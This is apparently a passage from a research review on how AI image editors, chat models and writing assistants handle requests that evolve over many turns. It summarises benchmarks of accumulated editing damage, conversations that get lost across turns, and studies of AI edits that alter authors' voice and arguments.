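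Fewer refinement prompts could mean that each one brought the image closer to what the person wanted, or that people with a grid of other ideas moved on sooner. The study can't show which, because nobody recorded what participants wanted at the start.

On average, participants changed at least one of the options HAICo had filled in in 75% of refinements. Wen, Phung and colleagues suggest that the original requests only partly specified what people wanted. One participant asked for Mexican-style art, saw "Aztec" on the menu and happily chose it. They may have left that detail open, or may have wanted something else before seeing the menu. Two others felt less agency with HAICo because they were mostly guiding and selecting its ideas. Five participants said ChatGPT was still useful when they already had a clear picture in mind.

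In the interviews, ten of the 24 participants also said that editing by instruction in ChatGPT was unpredictable, and four of those said it changed things they had meant to keep. One started adding "do not change the previous elements, only add" to their instructions. HAICo reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Four people said its images didn't always reflect the options they had selected, and three wanted to manipulate the image directly.

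### How small errors build up

Unwanted changes get worse when a person makes many edits in a row. If $I_0$ is the starting image, $e_k$ is the $k$th instruction and $G$ is the editing model, then

$$I_k = G(I_{k-1}, e_k)$$

Each edit starts from the last output, including any errors in it. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny demonstrated this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) by repeatedly instructing a model to "Make everything unchanged". The image drifted a little every time. After a few ordinary edits, the damage can include coloured noise, broken shapes and faces that no longer look like the same person.

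Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to training. Developers train editing models on clean source images, but in a long session the models edit their own slightly flawed outputs.

Edits meant to improve an image can also damage it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) reproduces two editing chains in which the instructions asked for changes such as better-formed hands or a clearer image. By the fourth and fifth edits, coloured speckles had spread over hair, clothing and background.

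### Ten edits in a row

To measure the damage, Zhao and colleagues built LME-Bench, a set of 100 scripted sessions with ten edits each. In each session, six edits are local, changing one object or area, and four are global, changing the whole picture, for instance its style. One session turns a computer-generated picture of a dog into an oil painting, makes the wall green, redraws everything as anime, adds a rubber ball and, six edits later, removes the ball.

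GPT-4o gives each edit two scores from 0 to 10, one for carrying out the instruction and one for keeping what should have stayed the same. An edit succeeds if both scores are at least 7. The *success rate* at edit $k$ is the share of sessions in which every edit up to and including $k$ succeeded. A session that fails at the fourth edit counts as a failure from then on, even if the remaining six edits succeed.

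The *collapse rate* measures visible damage separately. GPT-4o checks each output for lost content and for corruption that no instruction asked for. A session has collapsed once two outputs in a row are badly degraded, and it stays in that category. Since there are 100 sessions, the percentages are also numbers of sessions:

| Model | Success at edit 3 | Edit 5 | Edit 8 | Edit 10 | Collapse by edit 10 |
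|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 82% | 48% | 9% | 1% | 69% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Nano Banana | 67% | 66% | 63% | 56% | 0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 98% | 43% | 8% | 3% | 55% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 95% | 57% | 28% | 15% | 61% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 92% | 52% | 29% | 12% | 25% |

The first two models come from OpenAI, the Nano Banana models come from Google, and the last three are open models that anyone can download. If Qwen's later edits had been as reliable as its first three, about 93 sessions would have reached the end intact, but only 3 did. The types of edit vary, but the last two are always local changes, such as adding a potted plant, so harder instructions are unlikely to explain the drop in reliability.

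By contrast, a third of Nano Banana's sessions ended within three edits, mainly because the model failed at global changes. Of the remaining 67 sessions, 56 completed all ten edits, and none of the model's sessions collapsed.

### A second benchmark

*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests longer sessions, with 100 chains of eight edits. Qwen 3.5 Plus scores instruction following and content consistency from 0 to 10. If either score falls below 6, both count as zero for the rest of that chain. Visual quality is scored separately from 0 to 5, even after a failure.

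| Model | Instruction following, edits 1, 4 and 8 | Consistency, edits 1, 4 and 8 | Visual quality, edits 1 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75, 9.53, 8.83 | 9.79, 9.06, 7.51 | 4.17, 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65, 9.31, 7.99 | 9.58, 8.53, 6.80 | 4.19, 4.20 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02, 8.62, 7.11 | 8.72, 7.82, 5.81 | 4.22, 4.17 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73, 9.34, 6.38 | 9.60, 7.69, 4.52 | 4.27, 3.75 |
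| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 9.30, 8.31, 6.87 | 9.43, 7.51, 5.56 | 4.12, 4.05 |

GPT Image 2's lead over Qwen is much larger on one benchmark than on the other. On LME-Bench, GPT Image 2 completes eight edits in 98 sessions, while Qwen does so in 8. On MTEdit-Bench, the two models perform almost equally after eight edits.

Part of the reason may be that the judge scores consistency on LME-Bench by comparing each output with the one just before it, and on MTEdit-Bench by comparing each output with the original image. If the dog's face changes slightly with every edit, each change might be small enough to pass on LME-Bench, but the total change after eight edits would count against the model on MTEdit-Bench. For someone who wants to keep the original dog, the comparison with the original image is more relevant.

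Counting failed chains as zeros makes the later averages harder to interpret, because a middling average could reflect many failed chains rather than mediocre pictures throughout. For example, if GPT Image 2's surviving chains averaged 9 for consistency at the eighth edit, its overall average of 5.81 would mean that about 35 of the 100 chains had already failed.

On both LME-Bench and MTEdit-Bench, the best commercial models from late 2025 and 2026 keep their visual quality over many edits. Neither benchmark's long-chain results include the newer GPT-Image-2.5 Flare or Qwen-Image-3.0, although *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) lists results for both.

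### Objections to the benchmarks

Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACEdit* that most benchmarks of repeated editing are too short for damage to build up. Several stop at three or five edits. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had professional designers check that the instructions in *Omni IIE Bench* resembled real work, and they report sessions of up to 16 edits. But the average session has 4.35 edits, and by Dorfman and colleagues' count, only 9 of the 260 sessions reach ten.

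They object to LME-Bench because every session begins with a global edit. After a model repaints a picture in oils, for example, nothing in it is supposed to look exactly as it did, so comparing later outputs with the original can't show which changes were requested and which are damage.

Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Zhao and colleagues reported that one trained version of FLUX had a success rate of 38% after ten edits. Dorfman and colleagues retested it with another model, Gemma 4, as the judge and got 10%. MTEdit-Bench also uses a model as judge, so its scores may be equally sensitive to that choice.

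Dorfman and colleagues made their own test, EdiVal-10, with 252 chains of ten local edits to real photographs. For each photograph, they chose one or two objects that no instruction mentions, so any change to those objects is very probably damage. The objection about global edits is valid even though they have their own method to promote.

### Doing what was asked and leaving the rest alone

An edit meant to simplify ornate lettering can fail because the lettering stays ornate, or because the faces in the image change too. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures. Separate scores show that unwanted changes can increase while failures to make the requested change stay about the same.

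In *Edit-R2*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) tested 720 sessions of three edits each. GPT-Image-1's consistency score fell from 75 to 61 out of 100 between the first edit and the third. Its instruction-following rate, measured only on sessions that had succeeded so far, fell from 66% to 62%. On EdiVal-10, an ordinary FLUX model and a version that Dorfman and colleagues had trained for long sessions followed instructions about equally well, scoring 3.31 and 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was much larger for preserving the rest of the image, where the ordinary model scored 3.03 and the trained version 3.85.

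People want to keep the changes they have already made, so preserving the original picture isn't enough. In one experiment, Dorfman and colleagues gave their model the original photograph at every step. Consistency rose to 4.08, but instruction following dropped to 2.80 because the model began undoing earlier edits. For example, a stool it had turned yellow went back to blue. In another example, their finished model made a hiker smile as requested but also removed the sunglasses it had added earlier.

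Long chains of edits sometimes work. An ordinary FLUX model made 40 edits that kept swapping a dog for a cat and a living room for a beach, and the last pictures still looked clean. Dorfman and colleagues suggest that this works because the model keeps replacing the content and never has to preserve it for long. This is only one example, but it fits the rest of their evidence. The organiser's task is harder because she wants to keep her lawn and lamp through every revision.

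### Training models for long sessions

Several methods published in 2026 reduce the damage in open models. Zhao and colleagues have a model copy an image several times so that its own errors build up. They then have it edit the flawed copy, and train it to respond as a second instance of the model does when editing the clean original. After this training, the number of sessions in which Qwen completed ten edits rose from 3 to 44, and the number that collapsed fell from 55 to 2.

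The results were less favorable when Gemma judged the FLUX version in a retest. Training reduced collapses from 47 to 16, but the number of fully completed sessions rose only from 9 to 10.

Dorfman and colleagues train a model on sequences of real edits. The model works from its own previous output, while the model that guides it is given the clean original and all the instructions so far. This training improved quality and consistency on EdiVal-10. But on LME-Bench, the trained model completed 53 sessions and the untrained model completed 49, which is not a significant difference.

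Training examples for multi-step editing often come from running an editor repeatedly, so they contain the damage that builds up over the edits. Chen and colleagues instead had a commercial model draw four stages of an edit sequence on one large canvas, then cut it into separate images. Training an open Qwen model on 500,000 of these sequences raised its consistency at the eighth edit from 2.41 to 6.42.

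A smaller comparison suggests that the canvas accounts for only part of that improvement. With 10,000 sequences of each kind, the same model scored 4.44 with canvas data and 3.84 with ordinary multi-edit data, so the ordinary data provided about 70% of the gain in that test.

*MT Forcing* (2026) reports large gains as well. Its training method raised SenseNova-U1.5's scores after eight edits by 4.65 points for instruction following and 4.46 for consistency. Ye and colleagues' reinforcement learning had a narrower effect. It made a model better at following rules set earlier in the session, such as "all added objects must be red", but the model's consistency at the third edit fell from 79.9 to 78.5.

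### What a scripted session leaves out

In these benchmarks, nobody looks at the images and decides what to do next. The script continues even from a ruined image, and on LME-Bench it never returns to the original, whereas a person can undo a bad edit.

Retrying failed edits could make a large difference. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of failing, whatever happened before. A script that tries each edit once would complete ten edits without a failure about 11% of the time, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. Someone who spots every failure and retries that edit once would complete all ten about 66% of the time, since $(1 - 0.2^2)^{10} \approx 0.66$. So people could still often get ten good edits from a model with a low success rate on a benchmark.

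But people can only reject damage they notice. A face that changes slightly in each of eight edits may never look wrong beside the previous version. Two participants in the HAICo study asked for a side-by-side view to help them spot differences. Without one, the organiser may approve every edit and end up with a picture she would have rejected if she had seen it right after the first version.

The scripts also fix every instruction in advance, and Zhao and colleagues removed any that were ambiguous. A request like "make it feel calmer" would probably have been removed. A person might also decide to keep a street lamp that the model added by accident, or stop after the third edit because the poster is good enough, but a script doesn't allow for either. The benchmarks therefore measure how well a model carries out a known series of changes, but not whether a person with an unsettled idea would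 reach something she wanted.

Earlier versions of an image can help an editor make later changes, as well as letting the user undo a bad edit. Zhao and colleagues tested an editor called VINCIE, which can use the whole history of a session, including the original image. It completed all ten edits in 47 sessions when it had that history, and in 9 when it had only the latest output.

The organiser can get some of the same benefit by returning to an early, clean version and asking for all her changes at once. But the model would redraw everything she had added since that version, and the plainer lettering she had already approved might come out differently.

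## Simulated conversations in which a request emerges over several turns

When the organiser revises her poster over several messages, the model has to combine her latest request with everything she told it earlier. Researchers have tested this mainly on text, with one language model playing the user and another responding. The simulated user works from a complete request, so the researchers know what the final answer should be. They can run thousands of conversations that differ only in when the user provides each piece of information.

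### Splitting an instruction into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) take complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into "shards", which hold one piece of information each. One example is a maths problem about a boy called Jay, which they split into five pieces:

- the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight
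- the fact that the fight is with his sister
- his speed, 20 snowballs an hour
- his target, 60 snowballs
- the complication that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. But the problem already looks complete after the fourth piece, and a model that answers then will get 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. When a later piece adds the melting, the model has to drop that answer and start again.

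GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It opens with the general question, then reveals at most one further piece of the instruction per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. The conversation ends when the model being tested answers correctly or the pieces run out. That model can therefore make several attempts, but gets only one when it receives the whole instruction at once.

Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, to check that splitting the instruction had not removed anything important. They ran each of 600 instructions ten times per setting on 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the six tasks, the models wrote Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, answers to school maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about 20 documents.

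Every model did worse on every task when the information came gradually. Scores were on average 39% lower than with the full instruction, and the drop for individual models ranged from 34% to 50%. With the bulleted list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the new wording explains little of the loss.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues separate what a model can do on a good run from how much its results vary. If $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores over ten runs of the same instruction, then

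$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90} \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same split instruction typically differed by about 50 points out of 100. The researchers conclude that models mostly become less reliable and lose only a little aptitude.

That conclusion depends partly on the definitions. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, scored 100 or 0. A model that passes eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that passes only two. Aptitude can therefore stay high while the success rate falls sharply, and a small drop in aptitude means only that the model still succeeds occasionally.

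Making the models less random didn't make them reliable in split conversations. Developers can lower a setting called temperature to make a model pick its most likely next word more often. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to about 3 with full instructions but stayed at about 30 in split conversations, even when the simulated user's temperature was also at its lowest. A one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

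### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

Laban and colleagues think the main cause is that models fill in missing details with assumptions, offer a complete answer too early, and build later answers on it. In the coding and maths tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the final fifth. This is only a correlation, since the problem itself may affect how early a model answers. Correct programs from split conversations were also 27% longer than those from full instructions, which is consistent with models patching old attempts.

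Repeating the user's information recovered only part of the performance lost when instructions were split across turns. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 with split instructions. Adding a final message that restated every piece raised the second score to 76.6. The model scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces as a bulleted list in a new conversation, so something in the earlier exchange was still lowering its score. Laban and colleagues advise users who aren't making progress to ask the model to consolidate what they have told it, then take that summary to a new conversation.

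In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the proposed cause more directly. They took finished split conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. If the model's earlier guesses caused most of the loss, removing them should have helped a lot. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

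The average loss is small, but some individual effects are large. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the full instruction did, and replaced one reply at a time, regenerating everything after it. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, and sometimes rerunning a failed conversation unchanged also helps. In a check with one small model, Qwen3-14B, the replacements helped more than plain reruns did. A bad early reply can evidently ruin a conversation, but most replies made no difference, and the model's earlier guesses probably explain only part of the average loss.

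### Is the simulated user too passive?

The organiser would object to a neon saxophonist straight away, but the simulated user tends to supply its next fact without correcting the model's mistake. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this misleads the model, which can take the lack of an objection as approval. They consider an early guess a reasonable way to help, since people usually expect a provisional answer. On their account, models fail because they misinterpret what the user means, not because they can't do the task.

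Their remedy is a *mediator*, a language model that rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request and passes it to the model doing the task. To guide the mediator, another model compares failed conversations with the full instructions that worked, using five examples per task, and derives general rules for rewriting. Liu and colleagues tested this on the four pass-or-fail tasks, with the pieces in a logical order:

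| Model | Full instruction | Split | Split, with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's average for full instructions as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator clearly helps. On GPT-4o-mini it also did much better than an ordinary summary, which scored 54.7, or a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, which scored 56.5. But these results don't show that misinterpretation is the cause. The mediator gives the second model a clean request without the earlier replies, so it would also help if the problem were the model relying too heavily on its earlier guesses. One of the rules the mediator learned was to use details "provided exclusively by the user" and ignore the AI's responses,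 which fits that explanation.

Liu and colleagues also did not test how much of the loss would disappear if the simulated user were more active, for example by objecting to wrong assumptions. Their mediator is supposed to learn how a particular person expresses things, but every conversation came from the same kind of simulated user.

They also argue mathematically that bigger models and better training can't close the gap alone, because users leave out information that no model can recover. That may be true of real requests, but in this test the user has usually revealed everything by the end. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed most of the gap through training. They taught five small models to wait or ask for missing details, then trained each to answer at the end of a split conversation as it would if given everything in one message. On split maths problems,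 the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores.

Chen and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues that the models have the ability and that their behaviour is at fault. But Chen and colleagues' solution works only if the information is complete at some point. Jay's problem can be solved once the fifth piece arrives, but the information for a poster is never complete, and a model that kept waiting for it would be useless to the organiser.

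### What newer models find difficult

The original figures come from models of early 2025 and before. Two of the original researchers returned to the question in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), which tests three kinds of change separately. A user may reveal another detail, correct one (Brooklyn, not New York), or switch to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after asking the model to find one. Each kind of change happens twice, and the conversation always ends on a request with a known answer. GPT-5.5 scored as follows, in percent:

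| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Research by searching | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole request at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Corrects details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revealing information gradually now reduces performance only slightly in maths and database queries, but still reduces it a lot in research. Switching tasks does more damage in the first two. The software column covers only 50 problems, so a 4-point difference is two problems.

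When Liu and colleagues used the older method, which reveals at most one piece at a time, GPT-5.2 dropped from 94.5 to 69.6 on maths. Tack and colleagues' gradual-information test spread the details over only three messages. The two tests differ in other ways too, so it is hard to say how much of the fall from a 39% loss to a few points is due to better models.

Longer conversations don't lower scores in themselves, at least at this scale. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% on maths in four-message conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% with three added messages that changed nothing, but 82.0% in seven-message conversations with two changes of each kind.

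### Users who change their minds

A model may also keep following a request that the user has dropped. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measure this by treating a request as a list of goals and scheduling edits to it before the conversation begins. Each edit adds, deletes or replaces a goal. For a poster, the user might ask for green lettering and later change it to blue, or ask to leave off the date and then withdraw that request. The researchers keep a withdrawn goal in the test only if obeying it would change the grade, so a model can't ignore the withdrawal and still pass.

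Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, phrases the edits in ordinary language. After the last edit, it prompts for a final answer without restating the updated request. The researchers compare the share of tasks that earn full marks this way with the share when the model being tested receives the final request in one message. They call the failure "intent drift", but the difference measures how badly a model keeps up with changes to the request, not the changes themselves.

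All eight models did worse in the conversations than when they received the final request directly. The gap was 19 to 30 percentage points in the easiest conversations and 34 to 45 points in the hardest. The hardest conversations had more changes and, in a larger trial of the method, averaged about 37 turns. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on 79 of 125 tasks when it received the final request directly, and on 33 in the hardest conversations. It never got full marks on the 42 caption and summary tasks in either setting, so all its successes came from the other 83 tasks.

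Zhang and colleagues tested whether conversation length explained the lower scores by giving Qwen3.5-122B the final request at the start, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. Its average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 it got from a single message, while conversations of the same length with changing goals scored 0.469. This rules out length as the main cause. But the model also received the whole request at once in the control, so the remaining difference combines the effects of outdated goals and scattered information.

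In another experiment, the model acted as an agent in simulated delivery, shopping and travel services. It scored 0.697 when it had the final request from the start and 0.594 when the user's goals had changed along the way. When the user restated the final request at the end, it scored 0.720, closing the measured gap. The experiment tested only one model on 100 tasks. The gap also appeared only in partial credit, since the model completed 19% of tasks perfectly in all three cases.

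Restating the request helped less in other tests. On the 125 text tasks, a correct list of the current goals raised the same model's average score from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below 0.778. In Tack and colleagues' database test, a similar reminder raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75% after task switches, compared with 80% for a single request. The old conversation can evidently interfere even when the model is given the right goals, much as flaws from earlier edits persist in an image.

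Zhang and colleagues also built a tool, StateForge, that keeps a list of current goals and removes whatever the user has withdrawn. It raised the average score on the text tasks from 0.367 to 0.467. But in a later comparison with the same number of model calls, an ordinary recap did about as well, so the improvement may not depend on the list. The organiser can write a recap herself before she asks for the final version. Her recap will cover only what she can put into words, whereas these reminders came from researchers who knew the whole answer.

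### Training for the whole conversation

Developers usually train models to produce a good next reply, which favours a confident draft over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for what it leads to. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation from each candidate reply, and a program scores the result. If $m$ is the reply, $h$ the conversation so far, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the reward is

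$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

The score $R$ rises when the final result meets the goal and when a language model rates the conversation as engaging. It falls as the user has to read and write more. A question with no immediate benefit can therefore score well if it leads to a better document two messages later.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and report that it performed tasks 18.5% better than the best untrained version in simulated conversations. This is a relative gain from a low base. In maths, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. For documents, the simulated user steered the model towards an existing article, and the overlap between the resulting document's wording and the article's rose from 35.0 to as much as 38.5 out of 100. Ratings of the model's interactivity rose far more, but the training had directly rewarded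 interactivity.

They then ran a trial with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and answered a few short questions about it, so that they started with a rough idea. They exchanged at least eight messages with the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model, without knowing which they had.

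Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original. Instructing the model to ask questions without training it worked less well, and one participant complained that it kept repeating its questions. The trained model also sometimes asked for information people had already given, though the problem was milder.

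The trial is closer to creative work than anything else in this line of research, but satisfaction ratings show, at best, how close the document came to what participants wanted when they rated it. That may have changed during the conversation, since one participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of". Wu and colleagues had participants' short answers from before the conversation and could have compared them with the finished documents, but the paper reports no such comparison.

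### Requests with no right answer

Laban and colleagues left out creative writing because it is hard to score, and say they don't know whether models get lost in it. They expect the most trouble when each new detail changes the whole answer. Translation, which a model can do a couple of sentences at a time, showed no loss when they split it across turns. A poster is more like the snowball problem, since a detail like "few people" affects the layout, the mood and the amount of empty space.

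But in creative work, an early guess can help people discover what they want, which it can't do in these tests. The simulated user has its whole request from the start, so a wrong answer about snowballs teaches it nothing. The organiser realised from her first poster that she wanted plainer lettering and a street lamp. If the model had produced only clarifying questions until her request was clear, it would have made fewer mistakes, but she would not have discovered this. The low scores for early answers are therefore not a reason for image tools to hold back a first draft.

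It is also unclear whether real users would do better or worse than simulated ones. Laban and colleagues think their test underestimates the problem, because the simulated user never gives up and has almost always supplied every detail by the end. In an earlier study they cite, people who had to convey a complete instruction through chat included all of it only 34% of the time. But real users might do better because they complain when a model goes wrong, whereas simulated users are passive, as Liu and colleagues point out, and both views could be right about different users.

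None of these simulated users can change its goal in response to the model's work. In the split conversations the goal stays fixed, and in the study of changing minds it changes on a schedule, regardless of what the model produces. The tests can therefore show a model failing to follow a person's intentions, but not its work changing those intentions. A researcher could program a simulated user to start liking a street lamp it hadn't planned, but the result would depend on how impressionable the researcher had made it.

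## Writing experiments: what AI help does to an author's meaning and voice

Writing experiments study real people, who may change their minds because of what the model writes. The simulated users in the conversation tests could not do this. Essays also have an advantage over posters for studying intent, because researchers can check whether an essay argues for or against something and compare that with what its author believes.

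### Essays on money and happiness

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI. The other 55 had a chat window with GPT-4o-mini and could use it however they liked.

Before analysing the essays, the researchers sorted the 55 participants by how much they had relied on the model. Twenty-eight were light users, who said the model had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat records were consistent with this. They mostly asked for information or advice, and 12 refused to let the model generate any of their essay. The remaining 27 were heavy users.

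GPT-4o then judged each essay's position. Heavy users' essays were neutral 68.9% more often, in relative terms, than the control group's. The reported test result suggests that roughly seven in ten of the heavy users' essays were neutral, compared with roughly four in ten of the control group's. Heavy users' essays also had about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

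Compared with the control group, heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. The reported test results suggest differences of about 0.5 standard deviations for creativity and 1.4 for voice. Yet both groups reported similar satisfaction with their essays and similar difficulty writing them. The trial was small enough to miss a moderate drop in satisfaction, but not one anywhere near as large as the drop in voice.

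Light users' ratings and essays resembled those of the control group. But light use could still affect the wording. One person asked the model to make a draft clearer, then used its suggested opening word for word.

### Who chose to rely on the model

Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned access to AI, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may be more inclined to let a model write the essay, and would also be more likely to write a neutral essay unaided. The control group presumably included such people, but nobody can tell which of its 45 members would have relied on the model. Comparing heavy users with the whole control group therefore mixes the effect of AI with differences between people.

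Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. Suppose 42% of both the control group and light users wrote neutral essays, compared with 71% of heavy users. About 56% of everyone with access would then have written a neutral essay, 14 points above the control group. That difference could easily arise by chance in a trial of this size.

The researchers also didn't ask participants what they thought about money and happiness before they wrote. The opening questionnaire covered their attitudes to AI, their confidence as writers and their habits. Participants answered an open question about how well the essay reflected their views only after they had finished writing.

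Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-generated essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions". The trial can't show this, and so leaves the first gap unmeasured, because a neutral essay may accurately describe what its author thinks. "It depends" is a natural answer to the question, and even in one of the sample essays written without AI, the writer argues that money can bring happiness to some people.

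### Editing a finished draft

Abdulhai and colleagues studied a more cautious approach, in which a writer finishes a draft alone and uses the model only to edit it. They used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They made five kinds of request: a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar edit, completion of the essay and expansion of its ideas.

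The students made modest changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models changed much more and tended to push every essay the same way. On a measure of how far the mix of words had changed, where 0 means no change, most students scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48 for general revisions. In those revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%.

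Even a grammar edit could alter an author's argument. One student concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude's version began "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason so that it no longer supports the conclusion. Claude also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Under Anthropic's current constitution, Claude should avoid substantive changes like this when someone wants only a light edit.

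Abdulhai and colleagues give several striking examples, but they don't report how often a grammar edit reversed a conclusion.

Some of their labels also make the requests sound more limited than they were. The prompt for a "minimal" edit was "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which allows a model to change every sentence. On one measure of distance, these rewrites moved essays by 0.23 to 0.35, while grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini moved them by 0.04 and 0.05. The completion prompt told the model that it had only the first paragraph and should write the rest, so new content was inevitable.

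On another measure, GPT-5-mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 when the model had the expert comments and by 0.013 when it didn't. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Some of the extra change may have come from following the expert's advice.

The students' own revisions are a much better comparison than an untouched draft, but they don't show what the students would have accepted from an editor. Some might have welcomed a bolder revision than they had the time or skill to make.

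### What the distance between embeddings can show

Most of these distances are between embeddings of texts, much as the image experiments compared embeddings of pictures. A large distance shows that a text has changed, but the change could be in topic, tone, vocabulary or argument.

An embedding may place the student's original and reversed reasons close together, because "the perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" contain the same words and concern the same subject. A personal anecdote that a model rewrites as formal prose could end up much further from the original while making the same point. The distance between embeddings therefore can't show on its own whether the meaning changed.

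Abdulhai and colleagues used MiniLM embeddings as evidence that AI models change meaning, but *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) used them to argue that AI rewrites of personal stories mostly preserve it. The rewrites' average similarity to their originals ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, while randomly paired stories scored 0.22.

The disagreement comes largely from what each team compared the AI versions with. Almost any rewrite of a story about a break-up will be closer to the original than a random story about someone's job is, so van Nuenen's test is easy to pass. Abdulhai and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing the models' edits with the writers' own revisions. Neither comparison shows whether the AI preserved a particular claim. To find out, someone has to read both versions and preferably ask the writer.

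Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, because reviewers have professional reasons to be careful. For each of about 9,000 papers, they compared one review that a detector classed as human-written with one that it classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility and scalability. Their scores were also higher, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. The researchers call this "a full point higher" in their abstract, but the difference is 0.3 points.

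The two reviews of each paper came from different reviewers, and nobody knows what the reviewers who used AI would have written without it. The comparison therefore shows that the two kinds of review differ, but not that AI changed any reviewer's judgement.

### Asking a model to keep the author's voice

Van Nuenen tested whether writers can protect their voice just by asking the model to preserve it. He gave 300 personal stories, including oral histories and Reddit posts, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another asked only for a rewrite, and a third asked the model to improve the story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

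He then measured 13 features of style, such as contractions, word length and the use of "I". The table shows the average size of the change across all 13, in standard deviations:

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve and preserve voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

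Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%, but 85% of the features still moved in the same direction as without the request. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. Even without it, GPT-5.4 changed the style less than the other two models did with it.

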